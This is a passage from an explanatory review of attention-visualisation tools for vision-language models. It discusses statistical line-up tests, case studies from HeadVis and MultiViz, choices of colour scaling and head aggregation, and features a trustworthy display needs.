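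More recent work measures plausibility and faithfulness separately. *Patchwise Cooperative Game-based Interpretability Method for Large Vision-Language Models* describes a new set of human-marked regions for testing plausibility. Its maps use Shapley values, which estimate how much each patch adds, on average, to the probability of the answer when combined with different sets of other patches. The researchers also test the faithfulness of these maps.

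Resemblance to people can also mislead users of text models. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compares attention heads with recordings of human brain activity during a task of continuing abstract patterns, such as ABABCDC. The heads that most resembled the human recordings did not carry out the computation.

### Hiding the real map among decoys

*Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics* (Buja, Cook and colleagues, 2009) proposed the line-up, a method for checking whether a pattern in a chart is more than noise. It is named after the police procedure. An analyst hides the real chart among decoys made from data without the pattern. If someone who has never seen the real chart can pick it out, that is evidence that the pattern is real.

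A viewer who can't tell the real chart from 19 decoys has a 1 in 20 chance of picking it, which matches the usual 5% threshold for significance. If the viewer fails to pick it, the pattern may still be real. The viewer also has to be new to the data. Wickham, Cook and colleagues (2010) point out in *Graphical inference for infovis* that an analyst who has already seen the chart may recognise it.

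The main advantage is that nobody has to define the pattern in advance. Buja and colleagues treat the viewer as a detector that could respond to many features, including ones no one has thought of. Because the viewer judges the decoys in the same way, the 1 in 20 chance of picking the real display by luck covers all of these features at once.

A line-up for the word "knife" in one attention head could work like this:

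1. Choose a head using one set of pictures, then take a new picture that contains a knife.
2. Ask the model "Is there a knife in the picture?" and save the head's map for "knife".
3. Replace "knife" with 19 other nouns in turn, and save the map for each.
4. Show all 20 maps over the same picture, in random order and with the same colour scale.
5. Ask a person who hasn't seen any of them which map belongs to "knife".

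The first step uses a new picture because the real map would have an unfair advantage if the user had picked the head for how good its map for "knife" looked in the same picture. The user can instead repeat the search for every decoy, finding the head whose map for "cup" is brightest on the knife, and so on for the other nouns. If the best maps for unrelated words look just as good, the search alone explains the match.

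The choice of decoys determines what the line-up tests. Maps for other words test whether the map depends on the word, while maps for "knife" from 19 other photographs, laid over this one, test whether it depends on the picture. Randomly shuffled patches would make poor decoys because real maps are usually smoother, so viewers could pick out the real map without looking at the knife.

Several viewers can provide stronger evidence than one. If five people choose independently and at random, the probability that two or more pick the real map is 2.3%, and the probability that three or more do is 0.1%. But viewers who look at the same maps aren't fully independent. If all five had exactly the same taste and saw the same decoys, the probability that they would all pick the real map by chance would be 5%, compared with 0.00003% if they chose independently. Fresh decoys for each viewer would reduce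 the 5% to about 1%. Using several different pictures is a better way to strengthen the evidence.

Wickham and colleagues also describe a training exercise called the Rorschach protocol, after the inkblot test. The viewer looks only at decoys and reports what stands out. In their example, nine histograms seem to show that people do better on some tasks than others, although the data in all nine come from the same uniform distribution. New users of an attention display could practice on maps for words unrelated to the picture, and learn how often these maps still highlight an object such as a knife.

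Line-ups are an established method in statistics. *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference* (2014) cites a study that validated them by direct comparison with conventional tests, and *Colour Blinded by the Noise* (2026) still treats them as the visual counterpart of hypothesis testing. But nobody seems to have run a line-up on the attention maps of a vision-language model.

*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) reports a user study in which 200 people saw heatmaps over pictures with at least two objects. Participants chose which object the model was focusing on, without knowing the text that had produced the map. They then learned the correct answer and rated how well the heatmap worked. Their choices are more useful than their ratings, since a map can easily seem convincing to someone who already knows what it should show.

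*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) uses an odd-one-out test for features, which are directions in a model's hidden states that researchers extract with a second network. The viewer sees several text examples that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and has to pick out the one that doesn't. People were right 65% of the time on average over 56 features, and 78% of the time when the examples came from the strongest activations. A user who looks only at the brightest examples will therefore overestimate how clear a feature is.

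### From a hunch to a test in HeadVis

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) shows in more detail how to follow up a pattern in an attention display. The tool covers text models, and most of the examples come from Claude Haiku 3.5. Users can browse the inputs that activate a head most strongly, and in the internal version they can also enter new sentences.

One early head seemed to link the parts of a year. The tokenizer splits "1776" into "1" and "776", and the head attended from the second part to the first, as it did for other years in the examples. An analysis of the features behind these weights was also consistent with the head handling every year from 1000 to 1999.

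The researchers then tried different years in the same sentence. The head attended strongly only when the year was from 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the examples nor the feature analysis had revealed. The head also had two other functions, linking the parts of long words and measuring the width of a line.

Another head, in the middle of the network, was harder to understand. Many of its strongest weights connected places or people. In one text, it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", although he is better known for playing for the Nets. This was evidence against the obvious idea that the head links teams to their players.

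Luger and colleagues tried a few sentences of their own. The head attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than Modrić, who had played for Real Madrid. It attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only listed country outside Europe. They began to suspect that the head attends to the item that doesn't belong.

To test this, they generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in the same country, although one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. A head that ranked the cities at random would do this 20% of the time. The test could have shown the idea to be wrong, because both the sentences and the criterion for success were specific.

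The head's queries and keys support the same explanation. Once the average over countries or cities was subtracted, a country's query had an average cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of other cities. The hidden states of countries and their own cities were slightly similar (0.17), so the head's learned matrices reverse the relationship.

In one example that still made no sense, the head put a weight of 0.87 from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" on the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and when the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. Without that test, a user would probably dismiss the target as noise or a sink.

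That drop makes the effect look larger than it typically is. The median weight for the other 51 African countries was 0.27, so Ivory Coast was an unusually strong case. Zambia was still well below the median, and the name of its capital, Lusaka, had a similarly low weight of 0.10. The comparison with the other countries makes the single swap convincing.

The later head attended to "a" because an earlier head had added information about Zambia to that word's token. The earlier head took this information from "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. Luger and colleagues found the earlier head by ranking all heads by their weight between "a" and "chikumbuso". Their argument is incomplete because they don't report blocking this head to check that the weight from "Ivory" then falls.

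This is a reason not to dismiss strange targets too quickly, whether the target is the word "a" or a bright patch of wall.

The developers acknowledge that the tests have limits. When they returned to ordinary text with the odd-one-out idea in mind, many examples didn't clearly fit it, and some weren't about places at all. The 98% figure applies to only one kind of sentence. All these tests also measure where the head attends, so they don't show how removing it would affect the model's answers.

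A fourth head seems to pick out whatever content is relevant to what the model is about to write, such as the correct option in a multiple-choice question. All the examples that Luger and colleagues examined fitted this description, but it is too vague for a new example to contradict. They say they aren't fully convinced by it.

A user could test whether an attention head in a vision-language model locates knives by pasting the same knife into every part of a picture and recording the head's weights each time. A head that locates knives should give the knife high weight wherever it appears. If the head responds only when the knife is in the lower half, the user has found a limit that browsing photographs of kitchen tables would not reveal.

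### The value of exploring

Nobody would have thought to test for odd ones out without first seeing the strange weights in the display. More generally, Buja and colleagues warn that a data analyst who runs only planned tests risks "missed discovery", because the tests cover only the possibilities that someone has already considered.

The danger is treating a first impression as the result. *The garden of forking paths in visualization* (Pu and Kay, 2018) notes that John Tukey, a leading promoter of exploratory data analysis, called this "destructively foolish". VisQA's developers chose the 19 heads for "both" using a question that may also have been part of their test. VL-InterpreT's explanations of the maroon dress and the olives were never tested on new pictures.

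A tool can be useful even if most of the hunches users get from it are wrong. Suppose users form 100 hunches and 60 are false, roughly the rate in Zgraggen and colleagues' experiment. If they test each hunch on new pictures, with a test that accepts 5% of false hunches and 80% of true ones, 3 false hunches and 32 true ones will pass, so only about 9% of the hunches that pass will be false. If they instead check each hunch against the pictures that suggested it, nearly all 60 false ones will pass.

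A user can get new data by setting some pictures aside before opening the tool. Zgraggen and colleagues found that an analysis without such a reserve can do about as well if it accounts for every comparison the user made, including the ones that turned up nothing. Setting pictures aside is simpler with an attention display, because it is difficult to account for every comparison when a user may glance at hundreds of maps in a few minutes and remember only the best one.

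*General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) uses an ordinary statistical test to examine whether a particular head in the vision encoder CLIP detects animals. It tests whether the head's average response differs between labelled photographs with and without animals by more than chance would produce. Photographs of animals also contain more grass and fur, so a difference wouldn't prove that the head responds to the animals themselves. The natural next test would be to compare pictures that differ only in the animal.

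## Design choices across the tools

The same attention weights can suggest a strong association between "knife" and the knife in the picture, a weak one, or none at all, depending on how a tool arranges, combines and colours them. Two more tools broaden the comparison. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) presents BertViz, which draws lines between the words of a text. *MULTIVIZ* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that shows, without using attention weights, how a model combines words and images.

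| Choice | BertViz | VisQA | VL-InterpreT | LVLM-Interpret | MultiViz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit shown | Word or part of a word | Word, detected object | Word, patch | Word, patch | Word, pixel or object |
| Layout | Lines, thumbnails of all heads | Matrix, boxes on the photograph | Overlay on image and text | Overlay on the image, causal graph | Highlighted words and regions |
| Head selection | By eye | By k-number, word or object | By a statistic for each head | By hand, or combined in a relevancy map | None, as it doesn't show heads |
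| Summary statistic | None | k-number | Mean attention or a custom metric | Average over selected words | Gradients, feature weights |
| Normalisation | Weights sum to 1 over the words | Over the objects, colours fixed from 0 to 1 | Over words and patches together | Over all tokens so far | No fixed sum |
| Interventions | New text | New questions, head pruning | Edited text and image | New questions, painting on the image | Another dataset or model |
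| Examples in view | One | One, against about 1,500 questions | One, with the closest token from 100 examples | One | One, with others that activate the same feature |

### Matrix, lines or overlay

VisQA's matrix has 468 cells for the knife question, one for each pairing of its 13 tokens with the 36 objects. Every object stays visible, so a user can also see which ones received almost no weight. Jaunet and colleagues chose a matrix over lines to avoid clutter.

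With LLaVA-1.5's 576 patches, the matrix would have 7,488 cells, and each column would be about three pixels wide on a 1,920-pixel screen. The matrix would also break up the picture, because a patch directly below another in the 24×24 grid would be 24 columns away, so a knife would appear as scattered stripes. Jaunet and colleagues suggest grouping the patches into regions. That would make the matrix readable again, but a region that covers both the knife and part of the plate would merge their weights.

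BertViz lists the words in two columns and connects them with lines, which are thicker for larger weights. Each head has its own colour, so users can compare several heads of a layer at once. In a short sentence, it is easy to see that one GPT-2 head links "She" strongly to "nurse" and "He" more to "doctor". Vig suggests that the model may have a gender bias.

A line display of the knife question would need 7,488 lines for a single head. Selecting one word, as BertViz allows, would still leave 576. A line display for images therefore needs a threshold, a weight below which the tool draws no line. Since the weights for each word sum to 1, a threshold of 0.05 leaves at most 20 lines per word.

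But a threshold can remove every line to an object that receives attention. With a threshold of 0.03, a knife with an attention weight of 0.02 on each of its 30 patches loses all its lines, while a single background patch with a weight of 0.05 keeps its line. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the image also has no lines, so it looks the same as a head that puts almost no attention on the image.

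Xi and colleagues' tool traces links between patches from layer to layer and hides links below a threshold. They found that relevant regions have more of the strong links when the answer is right, but this result depends on which links the threshold counts as strong. A slider would let users check whether the pattern holds at other thresholds, and the tool could also show how much of the weight is hidden.

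An overlay keeps the picture's layout, so it is the most natural choice for showing hundreds of patches, but it can blur them together. LVLM-Interpret enlarges its relevancy maps with bilinear interpolation, which computes each pixel from the four nearest patch centres. If a patch of wall has a value of 0.30 and the knife patch beside it has 0, the border between them gets 0.15, and the colour fades out only at the centre of the knife patch. A bright patch therefore colours an area four times its own size, and attention to a sink next to a knife can look like attention to the edge of the knife. Drawing each patch as a square of uniform colour would avoid this.

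Smooth overlays also resemble the heatmaps from eye-tracking studies, which encourages users to compare the model's attention with a person's gaze. But people look at different things. *Tell Me Without Telling Me* (2025) reports that people who are good at reading charts focus more on titles and axis labels than novices do, at least on two standard tests.

Models and people show some similar patterns of attention. In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) found that a vision-language model's attention to an object was lowest when the object fitted the scene moderately well, and higher when it fitted very well or very badly. Studies of human viewers have found the same dip. An overlay still differs from a record of gaze, because a model's heads attend to many places at once while a person looks at one place at a time.

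### Combining the heads

Suppose a layer has 20 heads. One puts 0.90 of the weight of "knife" on the knife, and each of the others puts 0.02 there:

$$\text{mean}=\frac{0.90+19\times 0.02}{20}=0.064,\qquad \text{maximum}=0.90$$

The link looks weak if a tool displays the mean and strong if it displays the maximum. The median, 0.02, suggests no link, because it is below the 0.028 that the knife would receive if attention were spread evenly across all 36 objects.

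The mean can't show that one head is special, because it would also be 0.064 if all 20 heads put 0.064 on the knife. The maximum has the same limitation, since it would still be 0.90 if all 20 heads put 0.90 there. In a search through many heads, the maximum can also be high because of a chance match. In large models, the mean can hide a single strong head. With one head at 0.90 and 1,023 heads at 0.02, it falls to 0.021.

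A compromise is to average only some of the heads. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes maps of Gemma 3's vision encoder that use only the most focused heads in each of the last layers. If a tool kept five of the 20 heads in the example, including the one at 0.90, the mean would be 0.196. But a head that always attends to the same sink is also focused, so this rule could select five heads that highlight a patch of wall. It is safer to choose heads over 1,000 examples and then check them against human-marked regions, as Kang and colleagues did.

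A tool could fit twenty small bars beside the word, one for each head, instead of reducing the heads to one number. The bars would show the single high value as well as the 19 low ones.

### Scaling the colours

VisQA's colour scale runs from 0 to 1 in every map. Other displays stretch the colours to fit each map. A common way is to give the smallest weight the value 0 and the largest the value 1:

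$$c_j=\frac{\alpha_j-\alpha_{\min}}{\alpha_{\max}-\alpha_{\min}}$$

The next table applies this to two heads. In both, the plate has the lowest weight of the 36 objects and the knife has the highest.

| Object | Weight in a nearly uniform head | Weight in a focused head | Colour value in both maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate | 0.027 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Fork | 0.028 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| Knife | 0.029 | 0.60 | 1 |

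After rescaling, each of these three objects looks the same in both maps, although the first head gives all three nearly equal attention. On VisQA's fixed scale, the first map would be a uniform beige.

The fixed scale works less well with patches, because a weight of 0.02 on each patch of a knife would be almost invisible. Stretching the colours helps unless the map contains a sink. *CAR* (2026) reports that, for one image in the vision encoder of InternVL3.5-8B, the top 1% of patches received 4% of the attention in layer 10 and 25% in layer 23. In layer 23, these patches averaged more than 30 times as much attention as the rest, so a stretched map would show a few bright specks on a dark picture.

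One solution is to divide each weight by the weight every token would have if attention were uniform, and to use the same scale for all maps. The knife's value is then 1.04 in the nearly uniform head and 21.6 in the focused one. In a row of 576 patches, a patch with a weight of 0.02 has a value of 11.5, so the user can see it easily.

Peak brightness is also a poor summary of a map. *AnswerMap* builds its maps from the model's answers about parts of the image, and a map's highest value predicted whether the answer needed the image no better than chance (it scored 0.49, where 0.5 is chance).

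### Several kinds of evidence in MultiViz

MultiViz explains a model's answer in four parts. It shows how much each word and image region matters on its own, which words and regions the model combines, which features in the last hidden layer they activate, and how much each feature contributes to the answer. It also shows other examples that strongly activate each feature.

To find the combinations, the tool uses second derivatives instead of attention weights. Suppose a model's output depends on a word $w$ and a region $r$ as follows:

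$$f=2w+3r+5wr,\qquad \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial w\,\partial r}=5$$

MultiViz links a word to an image region using a second derivative of the model's output, which removes their separate contributions and leaves only their interaction. This ties the link to the output, unlike an attention weight. But a word is represented by a long vector, and MultiViz adds up the gradient's entries before taking the second derivative. If the interaction is +4 in one entry and −4 in another, the two cancel and the tool shows nothing.

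Liang, Lyu and colleagues tested how well people could predict LXMERT's answers with increasing amounts of this evidence. Three people worked in each condition, with 20 questions each. The agreement score is 1 if the three always agree and about 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance.

| Evidence shown | Correct predictions out of 60 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of each word and region | 33 (55.0%) | 0.39 |
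| Also word-to-region interactions | 39 (65.0%) | 0.50 |
| Also the input that activates each feature | 37 (61.7%) | 0.57 |
| Also other examples with the same features | 43 (71.7%) | 0.61 |
| Also each feature's weight in the answer | 49 (81.7%) | 0.86 |

The links between words and regions added 6 of the 16 extra correct predictions, as many as any other single step. With only three people per condition, one unusually good participant could account for the gain at any single step in the table. The final score is more reliable, because people using the full tool were still right 80% of the time on 100 questions.

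The study had no group that worked without evidence. The evidence may also give away the answer it concerns. If all the other examples for a feature show blue objects, a user can guess "blue" without understanding how the model processed this picture.

In another test, people used MultiViz to decide at which stage LXMERT had gone wrong. Their average confidence was 4.21 out of 5, compared with 2.15 for people without the tool, and their agreement was 0.60, compared with 0.14. But there were no correct answers to check theirs against, so the tool may have led them all to the same wrong explanation.

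The best evidence for MultiViz is a software bug it helped to uncover. Of the five features most active when LXMERT made mistakes, two related to questions about colour. On questions where "blue" was either the correct answer or the model's answer, LXMERT was right only 5.5% of the time. The cause was a widely used version of its object detector, which swapped the red and blue values of every pixel. This swap turns a typical orange (red 255, green 165, blue 0) into a bright blue.

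LXMERT often linked the right words to the right objects in these cases, so an attention map for a single question would have looked fine. The researchers saw the pattern only when they compared many mistakes.

### Maps for charts

Charts are a demanding test for a display because a question may depend on one bar and one axis label. *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (Dong and Crisan, 2025) multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, drops the negative gradients and adds up the heads. The resulting maps are similar to LVLM-Interpret's relevancy maps. In a companion app, users can choose which layers to include.

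The attention map changes a lot depending on which layer is shown. For a question about Samsung's market share, the map from layer 9 of ChartGemma, a small model trained on charts, highlighted the outline of the pie chart. The layer 11 map put more emphasis on the text, and the layer 13 map highlighted Samsung's slice. Dong and Crisan conclude that one map often can't represent the whole process, and they call interpreting the maps "more of an art than a science".

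They based some of their design choices on how the maps looked. They preferred one way of normalising the weights partly because it gave more focused maps, and they added layers together instead of multiplying them because this "captured more interesting artifacts". A deletion test of each version would show which is more faithful.

They also suggest that a map would expose a memorised answer, because the model would fail to highlight the right part of the chart. But a model could highlight the right bar and still recall the answer from training. Changing the bar's height is a better test, since a memorised answer would stay the same. A well-placed map can also accompany a wrong answer. When asked which city's metro had the most stations, ChartGemma highlighted the correct city, Shanghai, most but answered Beijing.

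The 2026 method from Hutchinson and colleagues leaves users with fewer decisions. It averages the attention from each word of the answer over all heads and layers, then projects the result onto the vision encoder's patch grid. It is fast because it needs no gradients, and users can't search for the head that best fits their expectations. However, averaging may hide the signal from a single head that finds the right bar in a chart when hundreds of others don't. Running Hutchinson and colleagues' deletion test on a few heads that reliably locate parts of charts would show how much is lost by averaging.

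### A display of attention that the model doesn't compute

A tool can also offer to display attention weights that a model does not have. Sisir Doppalapudi presented the 2025 package *Transformers Attention Viz* as a way to show how models such as CLIP and BLIP connect words with image regions. BLIP has layers in which words attend to image patches, but CLIP processes text and images in separate encoders and compares only the final vector from each, so it has no attention weights between words and patches to display.

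The top of the package's description on PyPI, an online catalogue of Python software, still advertises cross-modal attention for both models. But a table further down lists CLIP as "Self-Attention Only", meaning that words attend only to words and patches only to patches.

In the original announcement, the example for CLIP is the caption "a fluffy orange cat", with 73% of the attention on the word "cat". This figure is for a text token, so it presumably comes from the text encoder. If so, a user who changed the picture to a photograph of a dog would see exactly the same figure.

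For BLIP, the package shows real text-to-image attention on a 24×24 grid, but it doesn't fully support viewing the heads separately. According to the package's description, BLIP's maps are often nearly uniform, and this is normal. Some of that uniformity may come from combining the heads, as in the example with the mean of 0.064.

A designer could instead link words to patches in a model like CLIP by comparing their vectors. In *Needle in a Patched Haystack*, Zimmermann and Boussard studied maps made this way for ColPali, a system that searches documents by their appearance. They found the maps fragile and often misleading.

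### Large models, long answers and closed weights

BertViz can show a thumbnail of every attention head, which means 384 thumbnails for the text model BERT-Large. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 heads, and a model with 64 layers of 64 heads would have 4,096. Looking at each of the 4,096 thumbnails for one second would take more than an hour for a single question.

Storing the weights is also a problem. For an input of 1,000 tokens, 1,024 heads produce about a billion weights, and an input ten times as long produces a hundred times as many. *BertViz* may run slowly with long texts or large models, and its PyPI description recommends loading only some of the layers, which means the user has to choose layers before seeing them.

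A long answer produces many attention maps, one for each word. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025), a study of reasoning in VLMs, reduces these maps to a single curve. At each step, the researchers add up the attention on all image tokens and average it over the layers. They cut answers off after 250 tokens to make them comparable. The curve can show attention to the image fading as the answer grows, but it doesn't show where in the image the attention falls or whether it falls on a sink.

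Part of such a decline can come simply from the growing number of tokens. Suppose a head always spreads its attention evenly, and the input has 576 image tokens and 50 others. The image gets 92% of the attention at the start, but only 35% after 1,000 more tokens, even though the head's behaviour hasn't changed. Plotting the even share next to the curve would make this effect visible.

For long answers, a display is more informative if it follows only the heads that track what the model is describing. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau found a small set of heads whose attention moves across the image as the model describes each part.

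All of these displays need access to the model's weights. Dong and Crisan tested GPT-4o and Gemini on the same charts as the open models, but could only record their answers. Dong and Crisan's app, which runs open models, needs a graphics processor that costs about $1.80 an hour, or roughly $1,300 a month, so they don't keep it online all the time. VL-InterpreT's 100 saved examples take little computing power to browse, but they limit users to pictures someone else chose.

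Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of open models, now offers ready-made HeadVis pages and data for attention heads, including those of Gemma 3 27B. That model accepts images, but Neuronpedia generated all the data from text, so the pages don't show what a head does with image patches. For closed models, users have to rely on changing the input, as AnswerMap does.

### Features the evidence supports

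A **baseline map** should appear next to the map for the chosen word, with the same colour scale. The baseline can be the map for another word or for a general prompt, as in relative attention. If the image comes before the question in a decoder's input, using another word from the same question as the baseline requires no extra run of the model.

**Word and image swaps** should be as easy as selecting a head, and they need control edits for comparison. Merlo and colleagues used an image generator to replace objects in photographs with ones that fitted the scene better or worse. They also replaced some objects with new ones of the same kind, and the VLMs matched these to their names slightly better than they matched the originals. Traces of the editing may have made the new objects easier to pick out. A user who recolors a yellow shirt purple should therefore also recolor it yellow, to see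 whether editing alone changes the answer.

The tool should also report how much the answer's probability changes. *Saliency-R1* (2026) describes a convenient scale for this, which compares the edited picture with the original and a blank image:

$$s=\frac{\ell_{\mathrm{edited}}-\ell_{\mathrm{blank}}}{\ell_{\mathrm{original}}-\ell_{\mathrm{blank}}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log probability of the words in the model's original answer. If $\ell$ is −0.2 for the original image, −3.2 for a blank image and −1.7 after deleting the 5% of the image where the map is brightest, the score is 0.5, meaning the deletion removed half of what the image contributed. If deleting a random 5% also gives 0.5, the regions the map highlights matter no more to the answer than random ones.

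**Pruning with random-head controls** would add the comparison missing from VisQA's test of the 19 heads. Suppose pruning the selected heads lowers the answer's probability by 0.30. If 40 of 100 random sets of heads from the same layers lower it at least as much, the selected heads aren't unusually important, but if only two do, they probably are. At half a second per run, the comparison takes less than a minute.

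**A view over many examples** best protects against being misled by a striking but unusual map. Luger and colleagues write that a head's behaviour on a narrow task rarely matches its behaviour on the full range of inputs. Experts found VisQA's statistics panel hard to understand, so a grid of 20 randomly chosen pictures, each with the same head's map for a named object, may work better.

*AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) takes a more abstract approach and plots the queries and keys from many inputs together. In models that process only images, these plots revealed heads that group patches by hue and brightness. Such a head could explain why the leaf patches in VL-InterpreT's garden picture attended to one another.

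A view over many examples can also include the model's answers. Merlo and colleagues found that a VLM paid more attention to an object in its middle layers when it named the object correctly. Their prompts gave the object's coordinates, so the model didn't have to find it. A tool that recorded attention to the object and whether each answer was correct would let users check whether the same holds for the head and question type they are studying.
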